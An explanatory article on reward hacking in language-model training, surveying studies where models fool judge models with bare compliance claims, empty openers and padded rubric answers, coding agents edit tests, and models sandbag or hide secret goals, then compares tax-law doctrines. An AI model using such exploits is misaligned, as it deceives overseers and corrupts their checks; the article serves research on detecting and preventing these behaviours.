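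The model's ability to tell hard questions from easy ones may explain the difference. A model that can't tell them apart does best by giving up on every question if its overall accuracy is below the break-even point, which is 50% for $k = 2$, and by answering every question if it is above. Training for correctness alone reached about 45% accuracy on DeepMath and 68% on BigMath, averaged over the three difficulty levels. In the altered HotpotQA, the missing passages made the hard questions easy to recognize.

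The logarithmic score has a higher break-even point, about 65%, and it did worse than the Brier score on a toy task run by Damani and colleagues. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. With the logarithmic score, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, and its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% with the Brier score. On HotpotQA they saw no such collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%. But their test questions came with both necessary passages, while two-thirds of the training questions lacked at least one, so the test could not show whether the model had learned to give up on questions with missing passages.

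In practice, the logarithmic score does little harm to accuracy when its weight is small. Tan and colleagues had the model state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 and treated 0 as a probability of 1/202 to keep the penalty finite. With a weight of about 0.19 on the logarithmic term, accuracy on all four datasets stayed close to what training for correctness alone achieved.

But meeting the theorem's conditions does not guarantee good accuracy. One strictly non-hackable reward equals $c$ for a correct answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. On DeepMath, training with it gave accuracies of only 33%, 23% and 29% on easy, medium and hard problems, compared with 53%, 39% and 42% when only correctness was rewarded. Weak incentives may be part of the reason, since raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.016 to an honest model's expected reward, about half as much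 as under RLCR.

### Where the outcome is hard to check

All these rewards need a checker that can eventually determine whether the answer was right. News summaries, on which Africa and Ting found the most inflation, have no clear outcome to check. A developer must be able to check some outcomes but doesn't have to check them all, since scoring a random sample still makes honesty the best strategy on average.

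The model is also rewarded for predicting the checker's verdict, whether or not that verdict is right. If a checker accepts every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, a model that is right 60% of the time gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.64. Damani and colleagues limited their mathematics training to problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

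A checker may also check only some of the model's claims. Wu and colleagues trained a model to attach a confidence to each claim in a mathematical solution, but they checked only the final answer. They had to combine the confidences into one number before scoring, and one method was to multiply them. Ten claims with a confidence of 0.8 each then give a combined confidence of 0.11. That may be a good estimate for a solution that is probably wrong, but a reader who looks at any single claim sees 0.8.

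Their other method used the lowest of the separate numbers as the combined confidence, so for a combined confidence of 0.11, the model must give at least one claim a confidence of 0.11. With GPT-5 judging the individual claims on BeyondAIME, training with this method reduced the calibration error for claims from 0.46 to 0.26, while training with multiplication reduced it to 0.31. Even so, the reward depends only on the lowest number, so the model can give every other claim any higher confidence without changing the reward.

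## Claims of compliance read by a judge model

In *OPD Before RL*, a study from New York University and Meta, a judge model marks each criterion of a rubric as met or not met. The reward is the sum of the weights of the met criteria, divided by the sum of all positive weights. Faults have negative weights, so an answer loses points when the judge finds one. The rubric for a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature gives 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, 9 for mentioning that the ionization of water absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value should be given with the temperature of measurement. If these three criteria were the whole rubric, an answer with only the first two facts would earn 19/23, or 0.83.

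An answer that states only the first fact but claims to cover the other two might earn full marks if the judge accepts the claim without checking it. The judge in this study, Qwen3-32B, returned a list of true and false values with no explanations, so it never had to identify the passage that earned the marks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* calls this exploit surface pattern matching and gives the example of a model that writes "I have ensured safety" without doing the reasoning.

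### Training on RubricHub Science

*OPD Before RL* compares two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on RubricHub Science, a set of about 29,000 training questions with rubrics. In the first, the model learned by supervised fine-tuning to imitate the answers of a larger teacher model that had the rubric in its prompt. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own answers without the rubric. At each token, it learned to match the probabilities given by the teacher, which again had the rubric in its prompt. Both models then trained with GRPO against the same judge.

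A program flagged answers that mentioned the rubric or described their own correctness, structure or length. The judge then regraded those answers under stricter instructions.

| After 600 steps of reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning first | Distillation first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Average score, original | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Average score, flagged answers regraded | 0.404 | 0.889 |

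One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probabilities of a physical system's energy states. The fine-tuned model's answer described a derivation, added that it "is at least 7000 words long" (more than the judge's input could hold) and closed with "The response meets the rubric criteria." It scored 1.000, while the distilled model wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

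For the regrading, the researchers told the judge to give no credit for bare claims of correctness or compliance, and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. They then checked the quotations and removed credit if the quoted text was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer. They regraded 3,082 of the fine-tuned model's 4,096 answers this way, and those answers lost 0.57 points on average. The stricter instructions alone lowered the overall score from 0.830 to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it further to 0.404. The same judge could therefore reject most of these claims when instructed to do so.

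Some of the loss may come from sound answers being graded too strictly, but the distilled model had too few flagged answers to show how much. The two methods differed much less in a separate test, where GPT-4o-mini, also told to ignore bare claims, graded answers to held-out questions and gave the 7-billion-parameter models 0.815 and 0.829. The difference may be smaller because that judge is more lenient or because the tested models come from a different point in training.

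False claims also weakened the training signal. In 41.2% of the fine-tuned model's groups, all eight answers earned full credit, so a real derivation no longer scored higher than a description of one.

The claims may have started with the teacher. The researchers instructed it to maximize the total score without mentioning the rubric, and its answers may have combined real content with assurances that the content was there. The student could have copied the assurances, and reinforcement learning then made them more common. In another run, the researchers asked the teacher for a complete answer instead, without the instruction about the score. The student learned a different exploit, writing outlines such as an instruction to "provide a quantitative example" with no example after it. By step 896 a program flagged 42.6% of its answers as outlines, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677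 to 0.362. The outlines contained no claim that the content was present, so the judge's error did not depend on a false label.

### A fixed bonus for self-praise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built the judge's weakness into the reward. One judge scored the answer against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the answer explicitly praised itself. This is the earlier reward $R = c + b\,\ell$, with a rubric score in place of correctness. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health questions.

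| Model | Instruction-following test | Health test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without the bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Trained with the self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The answers became worse than before training, unlike in the arithmetic example, where the tag spread but accuracy stayed the same. On the instruction-following data, the self-praise exploit became clear only at about step 478, whereas a bonus for certain words took effect at about step 116. Early in training, self-praise was less common in good answers than in poor ones, so the rubric score probably slowed its spread at first.

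### Openers with no answer after them

Some judge models accept answers with no substance. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference solution and output yes or no. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted only of the words "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of its answers correct.

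They then tested ten strings on twelve judges and five sets of questions. The strings were a blank space, three punctuation marks, two English phrases that introduce reasoning, and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table gives the share of questions on which a judge accepted a string as a correct answer.

| Judge | Average over all strings and tests | Highest rate | String and test with the highest rate |
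|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |

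"Thought process:" can count as a false label because no reasoning follows it. A judge that accepts a blank space also makes an error, but not because of a label.

Larger judges were not safer, and Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because a large judge solves the question itself and compares the reference with its own solution, ignoring the submitted answer. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero, which fits this explanation. On open-ended questions from many fields, however, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Having the judge reason first and vote over five attempts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

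The most effective fix was to train the judge on answers that contained no solution. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time on average. Its agreement with human graders matched GPT-4o's, so it had not simply become stricter.

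Some newer judges resist these strings without such a repair. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried 14 kinds of empty or misleading answer on the 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which accepted essentially one kind. But these judges compare answers with a reference solution, which a judge with a rubric usually lacks.

### Which exploit training finds first

Training can strengthen only what a model already writes, so Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as the share of the model's answers that follow it multiplied by the share of those answers that the judge accepts. Their model wrote such patterns on its own only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so they mixed some into its fine-tuning data before running GRPO with 256 answers per step.

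Of 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In a later test with only two patterns, one made up 2% of the fine-tuning examples, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The other made up 1%, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. If the model had reproduced those shares exactly, each step would have included about 3.1 rewarded answers of the first kind and 2.3 of the second. The more common pattern spread first in both runs of this test.

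In four runs, the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, and each time the model exploited another. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted empty answer got about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy ones. The same effect strongly reinforced the lone tagged answer in the group of four wrong answers.

These results make the teacher a plausible source of the compliance claims on RubricHub Science. The two patterns together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, which was enough for reinforcement learning to amplify them.

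### Rubric gaming without a false claim

A model can exploit a rubric without saying anything false about its answer. In the question about pH, an answer might state that temperature matters but omit the heat of ionization, and the judge might credit the omitted fact anyway. Or the answer might include all three required facts among thirty other claims, several of them wrong, and earn full marks from a judge that makes no mistake. These cases would count as relabeling only if the answer falsely stated that it contained the required facts.

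Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both of these other weaknesses. To estimate judge error, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge since the last checkpoint that three stronger judges all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all the errors, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a multi-part requirement. In 18%, it inferred a statement that the answer never made.

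Even with the better judge, the problem of what the rubrics reward remained. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that require the judge to verify correctness or that forbid something carried 8.6%. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not.

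| Quality, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The answers had become longer and made more factual claims, including more wrong ones. Requiring quotations would not lower these scores much, because the required content is in the text. The rubric needs criteria that penalize errors and padding. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the same weakness in rubrics that language models write, where an answer loses no points for violating a requirement the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the balance of criteria and retrain, so their evidence that this balance affected the answers is correlational.

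### Rubric dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the wording of the criteria unchanged but randomly drops some of them at each training step, usually 30% to 50%. The judge scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is dropped.

They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to separate test questions. The table gives the stronger judge's scores.

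| Model size and test | No dropout, best checkpoint | No dropout, steps 400–600 | 50% dropout, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. For the larger model on science, the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected fell only from 37.3% to 29.5%. In every row, stopping ordinary training at its best checkpoint would have given a higher score than training longer with dropout. Finding that checkpoint normally requires a stronger judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and software measures how much less probability the model assigns to those answers when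 the rubric is removed. In all four of their main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores.

Yang and colleagues got better results when they dropped similarly worded criteria together. If three criteria state the same requirement and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement 50% of the time. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than no dropout, and so did a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ.

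Dropout probably does little against a general claim of compliance. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and one answer leads its group by a full point on a single criterion while another leads by 0.1 on each of the ten. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability one half, both answers keep an average lead of 0.5 before normalization, but the standard deviation of that lead is 0.5 for the first answer and only 0.16 for the second. A sentence like "the response meets the rubric criteria" can raise the judge's verdict on any criterion, so an answer that includes it is rewarded as steadily as one that is better on many criteria. Yang and colleagues did not test this case.

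### Checking claims against their source

A judge can be required to check such claims against evidence. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for AI agents that carry out long tasks, such as updating a savings report. An agent may end a task with "Done" whether or not the report is right. The verifier looks up the saved files and the record of the agent's actions, and a separate check compares each finding with its source before the finding can support a verdict. In one example, the report listed $1,147 of Amazon spending, but the account data showed $1,832.48.

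On 637 pairs of faulty and clean episodes, the verifier caught 97% of the planted faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean episodes. Sanayei and colleagues graded finished work and did not train a model against the verifier, so it is unknown how well the verifier would work on a model that adapts to it. Cost is also an obstacle. Grading 100 episodes cost about $298, so a training step with 4,096 episodes would cost about $12,000 at the same rate.

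## Rewarding honest reports of one's own faults

Models that break a rule often don't say so when they report on their work, even when they mention it in their reasoning. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave coding agents 20 small tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification, so no correct solution could pass all five. Three of the five models cheated in 65% to 86% of their runs by editing the test file or writing a special case for the contradictory test. They clearly disclosed the conflict in 27% of cases, although they recognized it in their reasoning in 95%.

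A separate verifier can look for such omissions, but thorough checking takes a lot of resources. OpenAI's confessions method, presented in December 2025, instead rewards the model for reporting its own faults.

### Two outputs with separate rewards

The model first answers the user as usual. Prompted by a system message, it then writes a report on that answer. The report should list every explicit or implicit objective the answer should have met, analyze whether it met each one, and note any uncertainties or judgment calls. A judge model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way.

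In the GRPO examples so far, one advantage applied to every token in an output. Here the answer and the report have separate rewards, and each reward trains only its own part of the output. Suppose a model passes a programming test by writing a special case for it, and the answer earns 1 point. If the model admits this in the report and the judge accepts the admission, the report also earns 1 point, and the answer keeps its own. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to an anonymous tip line that pays wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained.

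If the developer instead took back the answer's point after an admission and trained both parts on the total, an admission would earn 1 point. A denial would earn 1 point, plus another if it fooled the judge. Penalizing a model for stating a bad intention can teach it to hide the intention. Ozer and Nti cite earlier work in which models learned to hide reward hacking from monitors that read their reasoning.

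The separation also protects the quality of the answer. If the report's reward also trained the answer, a model could earn that reward by failing obviously and saying so, much as Damani and colleagues' model gave trivial answers and reported zero confidence in them.

Both rewards still adjust the same weights, so training the reports could change the answers indirectly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of added weights that the software switches off while the model writes its answer. Asking for a separate report may achieve little if the report isn't trained. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a structured record that the model wrote in the same pass as its answer, and found that the record mirrored the answer's prose.

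### The word-count experiment

OpenAI also tested what happens when the model can fool the judge. The researchers used a weaker model, which was bad at counting, to judge both the answers and the reports on tasks that set a word count for each sentence.

One prompt was a request for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model wrote that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)", "(18)" and "(12)" after the first three sentences. In the English translation OpenAI published, these sentences have 11, 19 and 20 words, though the counts in the original language may differ.

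Each bracketed number is a declared label, and the weak judge often accepted it. As training went on, the judge detected fewer of the answers that broke the word limits. Its scores rose, while a stronger evaluator found that the answers were getting worse.

The reports improved over the same period. In the chef example, the model reported that it had described the sport as asked but had missed the word counts, even though it had annotated each sentence. By the end of training, it admitted the failure for nearly 100% of the answers that broke the limits, although the same weak judge determined the reports' reward.

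Barak and colleagues note that the reports were also highly accurate for answers that met the limits, so the model had not simply learned to admit failure every time. A model that did so would also score 100% on this measure. The experiment did not include a run that rewarded answers in the same way but did not reward reports, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from rewarding the reports. Even without that reward, a model that learns a trick during training might become better at describing it when asked.

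### When an admission is easier to get accepted

Barak and colleagues argue that the model exploits the judge in its answers but not in its reports because honesty is the easiest way to earn the report's reward. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of passing the tests for a hard programming problem with a real solution and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a hack, so the hack earns more on average. In the report, a false claim of compliance might also have a 50% chance of success, but the model can show how it hacked the test far more easily than it could have solved the problem. Admitting the hack earns more on average than denying it if the judge accepts the admission more than half the time.

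Let $v$ be the probability that the judge accepts a true admission, and $u$ the probability that it accepts a false denial. Admitting a fault earns more reward on average than denying it when $v > u$. This is a version of the earlier condition that a false label must lose more reward than a true one, since the expected loss is $1-u$ for a false denial and $1-v$ for a true admission. Barak and colleagues expect $v$ to be high because the model can point to evidence of what it did, and the judge needs to verify only the admitted fault instead of searching the whole answer. Both reasons apply best to blatant hacks.

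However, an answer that has fooled the judge once may well fool it again. Suppose half of a model's hacked answers look convincing, and the judge accepts a denial for 90% of these and 10% of the rest. Suppose also that it accepts an admission for 80% of both kinds.

| Course | Average reward for the report |
|---|---|
| Always deny | 0.50 |
| Always admit | 0.80 |
| Deny if the answer looks convincing, otherwise admit | 0.85 |

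The last strategy requires the model to predict the judge's verdict. It did not become dominant in the word-count experiment, perhaps because the judge could tell from an admission which sentence to recount.

Honest reports of subtle faults are harder to reward. A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues imagined a model that had tampered with a measurement in a complicated way. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering unaided, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it inaccurate. If an accepted report earns 1 point and a rejected one earns nothing, the model averages 0.999 points by staying silent and 0.95 by admitting the tampering. It could then list a few small, true faults and omit the serious one.

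Judge models sometimes reject true reports. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), models checked a reporter's honesty against a verified record. Even when the report agreed with the record and nothing else had changed, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model called the reporter a liar 38% of the time. That task differs from grading a confession, but the result suggests that a developer should measure $v$ rather than assume it is close to 1.

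In reply to the commenter, Barak and colleagues said they were exploring judges that use more computation than the model they judge, and a heavy penalty for leaving tampering out of the report. Tax law creates a similar incentive by setting higher penalties for undisclosed transactions. With the commenter's figures, the penalty for omitting tampering would have to exceed 49 points, because it would apply to only one in a thousand reports that omit it.

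The commenter proposed a bonus for the worst fault the model accurately admits. Here a bonus of slightly more than 0.05 would be enough. But if the judge understood the explanation only 20% of the time, the bonus would have to be about 4. A model that had done nothing wrong could then gain by inventing a serious fault, provided the judge believed it more than 20% of the time. The developer would again be rewarding a label, and the model could get the bonus by describing good behavior as bad.

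### Results on other tasks

OpenAI evaluated the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior, most of them unlike its training tasks. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to report it in 4.4% of all answers. Those answers include ones with no fault to report, so the share of faults that went unreported was higher.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a breakdown for five tests of hallucination (a model stating invented facts). The figures add up to 95.3%.

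| Answer | Model admitted hallucinating | Model did not admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a hallucination | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Contained none | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model did not report about 7% of its hallucinations. It also reported hallucinations in about a fifth of the answers that had none, so a developer could not treat every report as proof of a fault. In 11 of the 12 evaluations, the model reported its misbehavior at least half the time.

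Barak and colleagues later compared reports from before and after a newer training run. A judge sorted the reports by whether the model tied the bad behavior to an objective it had failed, mentioned the behavior elsewhere, said it was unsure, left it out or denied it. When the model had misbehaved, training mainly produced more reports that tied the behavior to a failed objective and fewer that expressed uncertainty. When it had behaved well, training changed little, since most of the earlier reports were already correct.

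After training, results were worse on a test of sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The prompt stated that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. The trained model often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it did so to avoid scoring above 50%. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline. In the discussion of the post, they agreed that the reports are better at showing what a model did than why. Finding the reason usually requires running the same prompt without the statement about deployment and comparing the scores.

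Another commenter objected that the trained model did worse than the untrained one on this test, one of the few where researchers have independent evidence of the motive. If report training reveals reward hacking but makes other misconduct harder to find, a developer could easily miss the second effect. Barak and colleagues said they would study it before using the method in deployed models.

Most of the other missed faults occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. That fits the argument about ease, because a model cannot present evidence of a fault it has not identified. So the reports help least with errors that both the model and the judge overlook.

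Barak and colleagues concede that the form of the report is another limit, because a model might answer honestly about the objectives it lists without revealing a problem nobody thought to ask about. A written chain of reasoning can reveal such problems by accident. They gave a monitoring model the reasoning, the report or both, and in many tests it did worse with the report than with the reasoning. These tests mostly measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which the reports were not designed to cover. The reports also worked when the model had written no reasoning.

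### Honesty or thoroughness

Better reports do not prove that training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already admitted many faults when asked, and OpenAI researchers found no deliberate omissions in its reports before or after training. The training may only have made the reports more thorough. More thorough reports are useful to a developer, but they do not show that the method would work on a model whose reports were false before training. A better test would start with a model that conceals its faults even when asked directly.

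Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, came closer to this by giving the model a reason to conceal. They trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, not a reward, on 770 short dialogues. In half of them, the assistant gives a false answer to a school-level question. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly.

In the test, GPT-4.1 received a secret goal in its system prompt alongside the user's task and was instructed to keep that goal confidential. One goal was to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. When asked afterwards, the original model never admitted to a hidden goal. The fine-tuned model's replies almost perfectly distinguished runs with a secret goal from runs without one. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false admissions, was 0.98 out of 1. It still pursued the secret goals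 about as often as before.

The effect depended on training the model both to give false answers and to admit them. When Li and colleagues trained only the admissions, detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model revealed no details of its goals on any of them. Training on false answers alone had lowered the accuracy of the model's later admissions from 99% to 72%, which left errors for the admission training to correct. Training a model to report its faults may therefore do little to improve its honesty if its reports are already honest.

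Another variant used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training the model to admit errors it did not recognize removed most of the effect, while training it to report what it apparently believed preserved much of it. A judge that knows the right answer and penalizes a model for honestly reporting a mistaken belief could therefore weaken the honesty the developer wants, though this experiment did not use reinforcement learning.

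The fine-tuning also made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow system instructions that conflicted with the user's, with compliance falling from 72% to 61%. The order to keep the goal secret was a system instruction, so some of the model's new candor may come from this drop in compliance, though Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main cause. They also caution that a goal stated in a prompt may be easier to report than one the model acquired through training.

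A small independent replication of the word-count experiment used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The model did not start writing the bracketed numbers on its own, so the prompt asked for them. Its reports became more accurate over 100 training steps, but a program that counted the words set the reward, so the experiment did not test whether honesty earns more reward when the judge is weak. The replication did support the idea that confusion contributes to false reports. When models without report training had to number every word before reporting, most of their false reports disappeared. A system prompt that pressured models to look compliant did little harm, but an explicit order to claim full compliance regardless of the truth cut admissions to about 3% of failed answers, and the report training did not change that.

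## How tax courts look past a label

Tax statutes often define a category by formal conditions, much as a format reward lists the tags an answer must contain, and anyone who meets the conditions pays less. But in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court denied the label to a taxpayer who had met every condition.

### Gregory v. Helvering

Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of United Mortgage Company, which in turn owned 1,000 shares of a company called Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had simply handed them to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend, at the high rates for ordinary income. But under the Revenue Act of 1928, shareholders owed no tax on shares they received in a "reorganization", and the definition of that word included a transfer of assets from one company to another under the same control. Gregory therefore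 took a longer route:

1. On September 18, 1928, she set up a new company, Averill Corporation.
2. Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory.
3. On September 24, she dissolved Averill, received the Monitor shares as its owner, and sold them the same day for $133,333.33.

She called the transfer a reorganization and declared only a capital gain of $76,007.88. The tax authorities said this made her tax about $10,000 too low.

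Averill was a valid company, and the transfer fitted the words of the statute. The Board of Tax Appeals, then the trial court for tax cases, accepted the label, but the appeals court rejected it. Judge Learned Hand wrote in the appeals court's opinion that facts can match the dictionary meaning of every term in a definition and still fall outside what Congress meant to cover. The provision was meant to let businesses rearrange their holdings for business reasons.

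The Supreme Court agreed unanimously. It read "transfer" to mean a transfer made under a plan to reorganize a corporate business, and Averill had never done any business and was never intended to. The Court called the arrangement "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization".

In the same opinion, the Court protected ordinary tax planning. It wrote that the right to reduce one's taxes "by means which the law permits, cannot be doubted". It put Gregory's motive aside and asked whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". A company that reorganizes a real business partly to save tax therefore keeps the label. Gregory lost it because she had not done what the label described.

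### Knetsch and Frank Lyon

The label at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Knetsch v. United States* (1960) was "interest", which taxpayers could deduct from their income if they paid it on a debt. In December 1953, Karl Knetsch, aged 60, bought bonds from an insurance company for $4,004,000. The bonds would pay him a monthly income from the age of 90. He paid $4,000 in cash and borrowed the rest from the company, which could recover the loan only from the bonds. He owed 3.5% interest a year on the loan while the bonds grew at 2.5%, so he was bound to lose money before tax.

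Knetsch prepaid $140,000 of interest for the first year. Five days after the purchase, he borrowed back $99,000 of the value the bonds would gain that year, and he did much the same a year later. Over 1953 and 1954 he paid the company $294,570 and received $203,000 in new loans, a net cost of $91,570. The deductions would have saved him and his wife $233,298 in tax.

The bonds' stated payout was $90,171 a month, but Knetsch borrowed nearly all of their growth every year. If he had continued, only $1,000 would have been left at maturity, which would have paid $43 a month. The Court concluded that he could gain nothing of substance except the deduction, and that the $91,570 was the company's fee for providing a facade of loans.

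In *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the form of the deal. Worthen Bank sold its unfinished headquarters to the Frank Lyon Company and immediately leased the building back, like the company in the earlier example that sold its machinery. The government argued that Lyon had only helped finance the bank's own building and so could not claim an owner's deductions. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two.

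The appeals court had set out much of the history in *Frank Lyon Co. v. U.S.* Worthen, a bank, had failed to arrange the financing it first planned, and the sale and leaseback satisfied both state and federal bank regulators. Worthen then negotiated at arm's length with several investors. New York Life, the long-term lender, insisted on approving the buyer.

| | Knetsch | Frank Lyon |
|---|---|---|
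| Other parties | One insurer, which sold the bonds and lent the price | A bank, its regulators, outside lenders and rival investors |
| Who bore the debt | Nobody beyond the value of the bonds | Lyon, which also put in $500,000 of its own money |
| Effect apart from tax | A certain loss | Rent and ownership, with a risk that the bank would default |
| Reason apart from tax | None that the Court could find | Banking rules and the need for finance |

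Both deals saved tax, so the saving alone cannot explain why the Court accepted Lyon's label and rejected Knetsch's. Lyon's liability probably mattered most. If the bank had stopped paying rent, Lyon would still have owed New York Life, whereas Knetsch could walk away from a $4 million debt and did so in 1956. The Court described the Lyon deal as more than "tax-avoidance features that have meaningless labels attached".

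### Economic position and purpose

Courts turned these decisions into two tests, together known as the economic substance doctrine. Under the objective test, courts compare the taxpayer's economic position with and without the transaction, ignoring tax. Under the subjective test, they examine whether the taxpayer had a purpose other than saving tax. The U.S. Tax Court's *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025) contains unusually full evidence on both.

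Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, set up two microcaptives, which are small insurance companies owned by the people whose businesses they insure. His medical businesses deducted the premiums they paid, and a qualifying microcaptive owed tax only on its investment income. The money could therefore move between his companies largely untaxed, provided the payments really were insurance premiums.

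The court traced the payments and found no meaningful change in Patel's position apart from tax. The microcaptives paid 51% of their premiums into a shared pool, and much of that money returned to them within a year. Patel's businesses paid the microcaptives a total of just over $4.5 million, while paying ordinary insurers between $68,000 and $106,000 a year for policies that covered many of the same risks.

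The equivalent check for a language model would change the label on its output and measure what else changes. Tu and colleagues did this by forcing their trained model into non-thinking mode, and its answers became only about 13% shorter. The label had little effect on the work, just as the word "premium" had little effect on who held Patel's money.

To determine purpose, the court relied on emails and the order of events. Patel's assistant asked "what the max is that we can pay into the captive", and the actuary who was supposed to calculate the premiums changed them on request. Patel's adviser wrote the business plan after Patel had decided to form the company. Patel said a medical malpractice incident had led him to form a microcaptive, but he never insured malpractice through one.

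A model leaves no emails that could reveal its motive. Its written reasoning sometimes contains something close to one, as in OpenAI's word-count experiment, but training can teach a model to leave such remarks out. Comparing training runs, as Africa and Ting did, gives better evidence of what the reward caused. This comparison can't establish an intention, but designing a reward doesn't require establishing one.

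### The step transaction doctrine

Taxpayers can also divide one transaction into several, each with a harmless label. In *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945), a company negotiated the sale of an asset, then gave the asset to its two shareholders as a dividend, and they sold it to the same buyer. The Supreme Court treated this as a sale by the company, so the company owed the tax.

Courts use three versions of this step transaction doctrine to decide when to join separate steps together.

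| Version | When the court joins the steps | Evidence | Equivalent check on a model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | The parties had to take the later steps once they took the first | Contracts and options | Does the software force what follows the label, as an enforced length cap does? |
| Interdependence | The early steps would have been pointless without the later ones | What each step achieves alone | Does the solution still work if one tagged step is deleted? |
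| End result | The parties intended the final result from the start | Plans, memos and timing | Does the whole output score the same after the tags are removed? |

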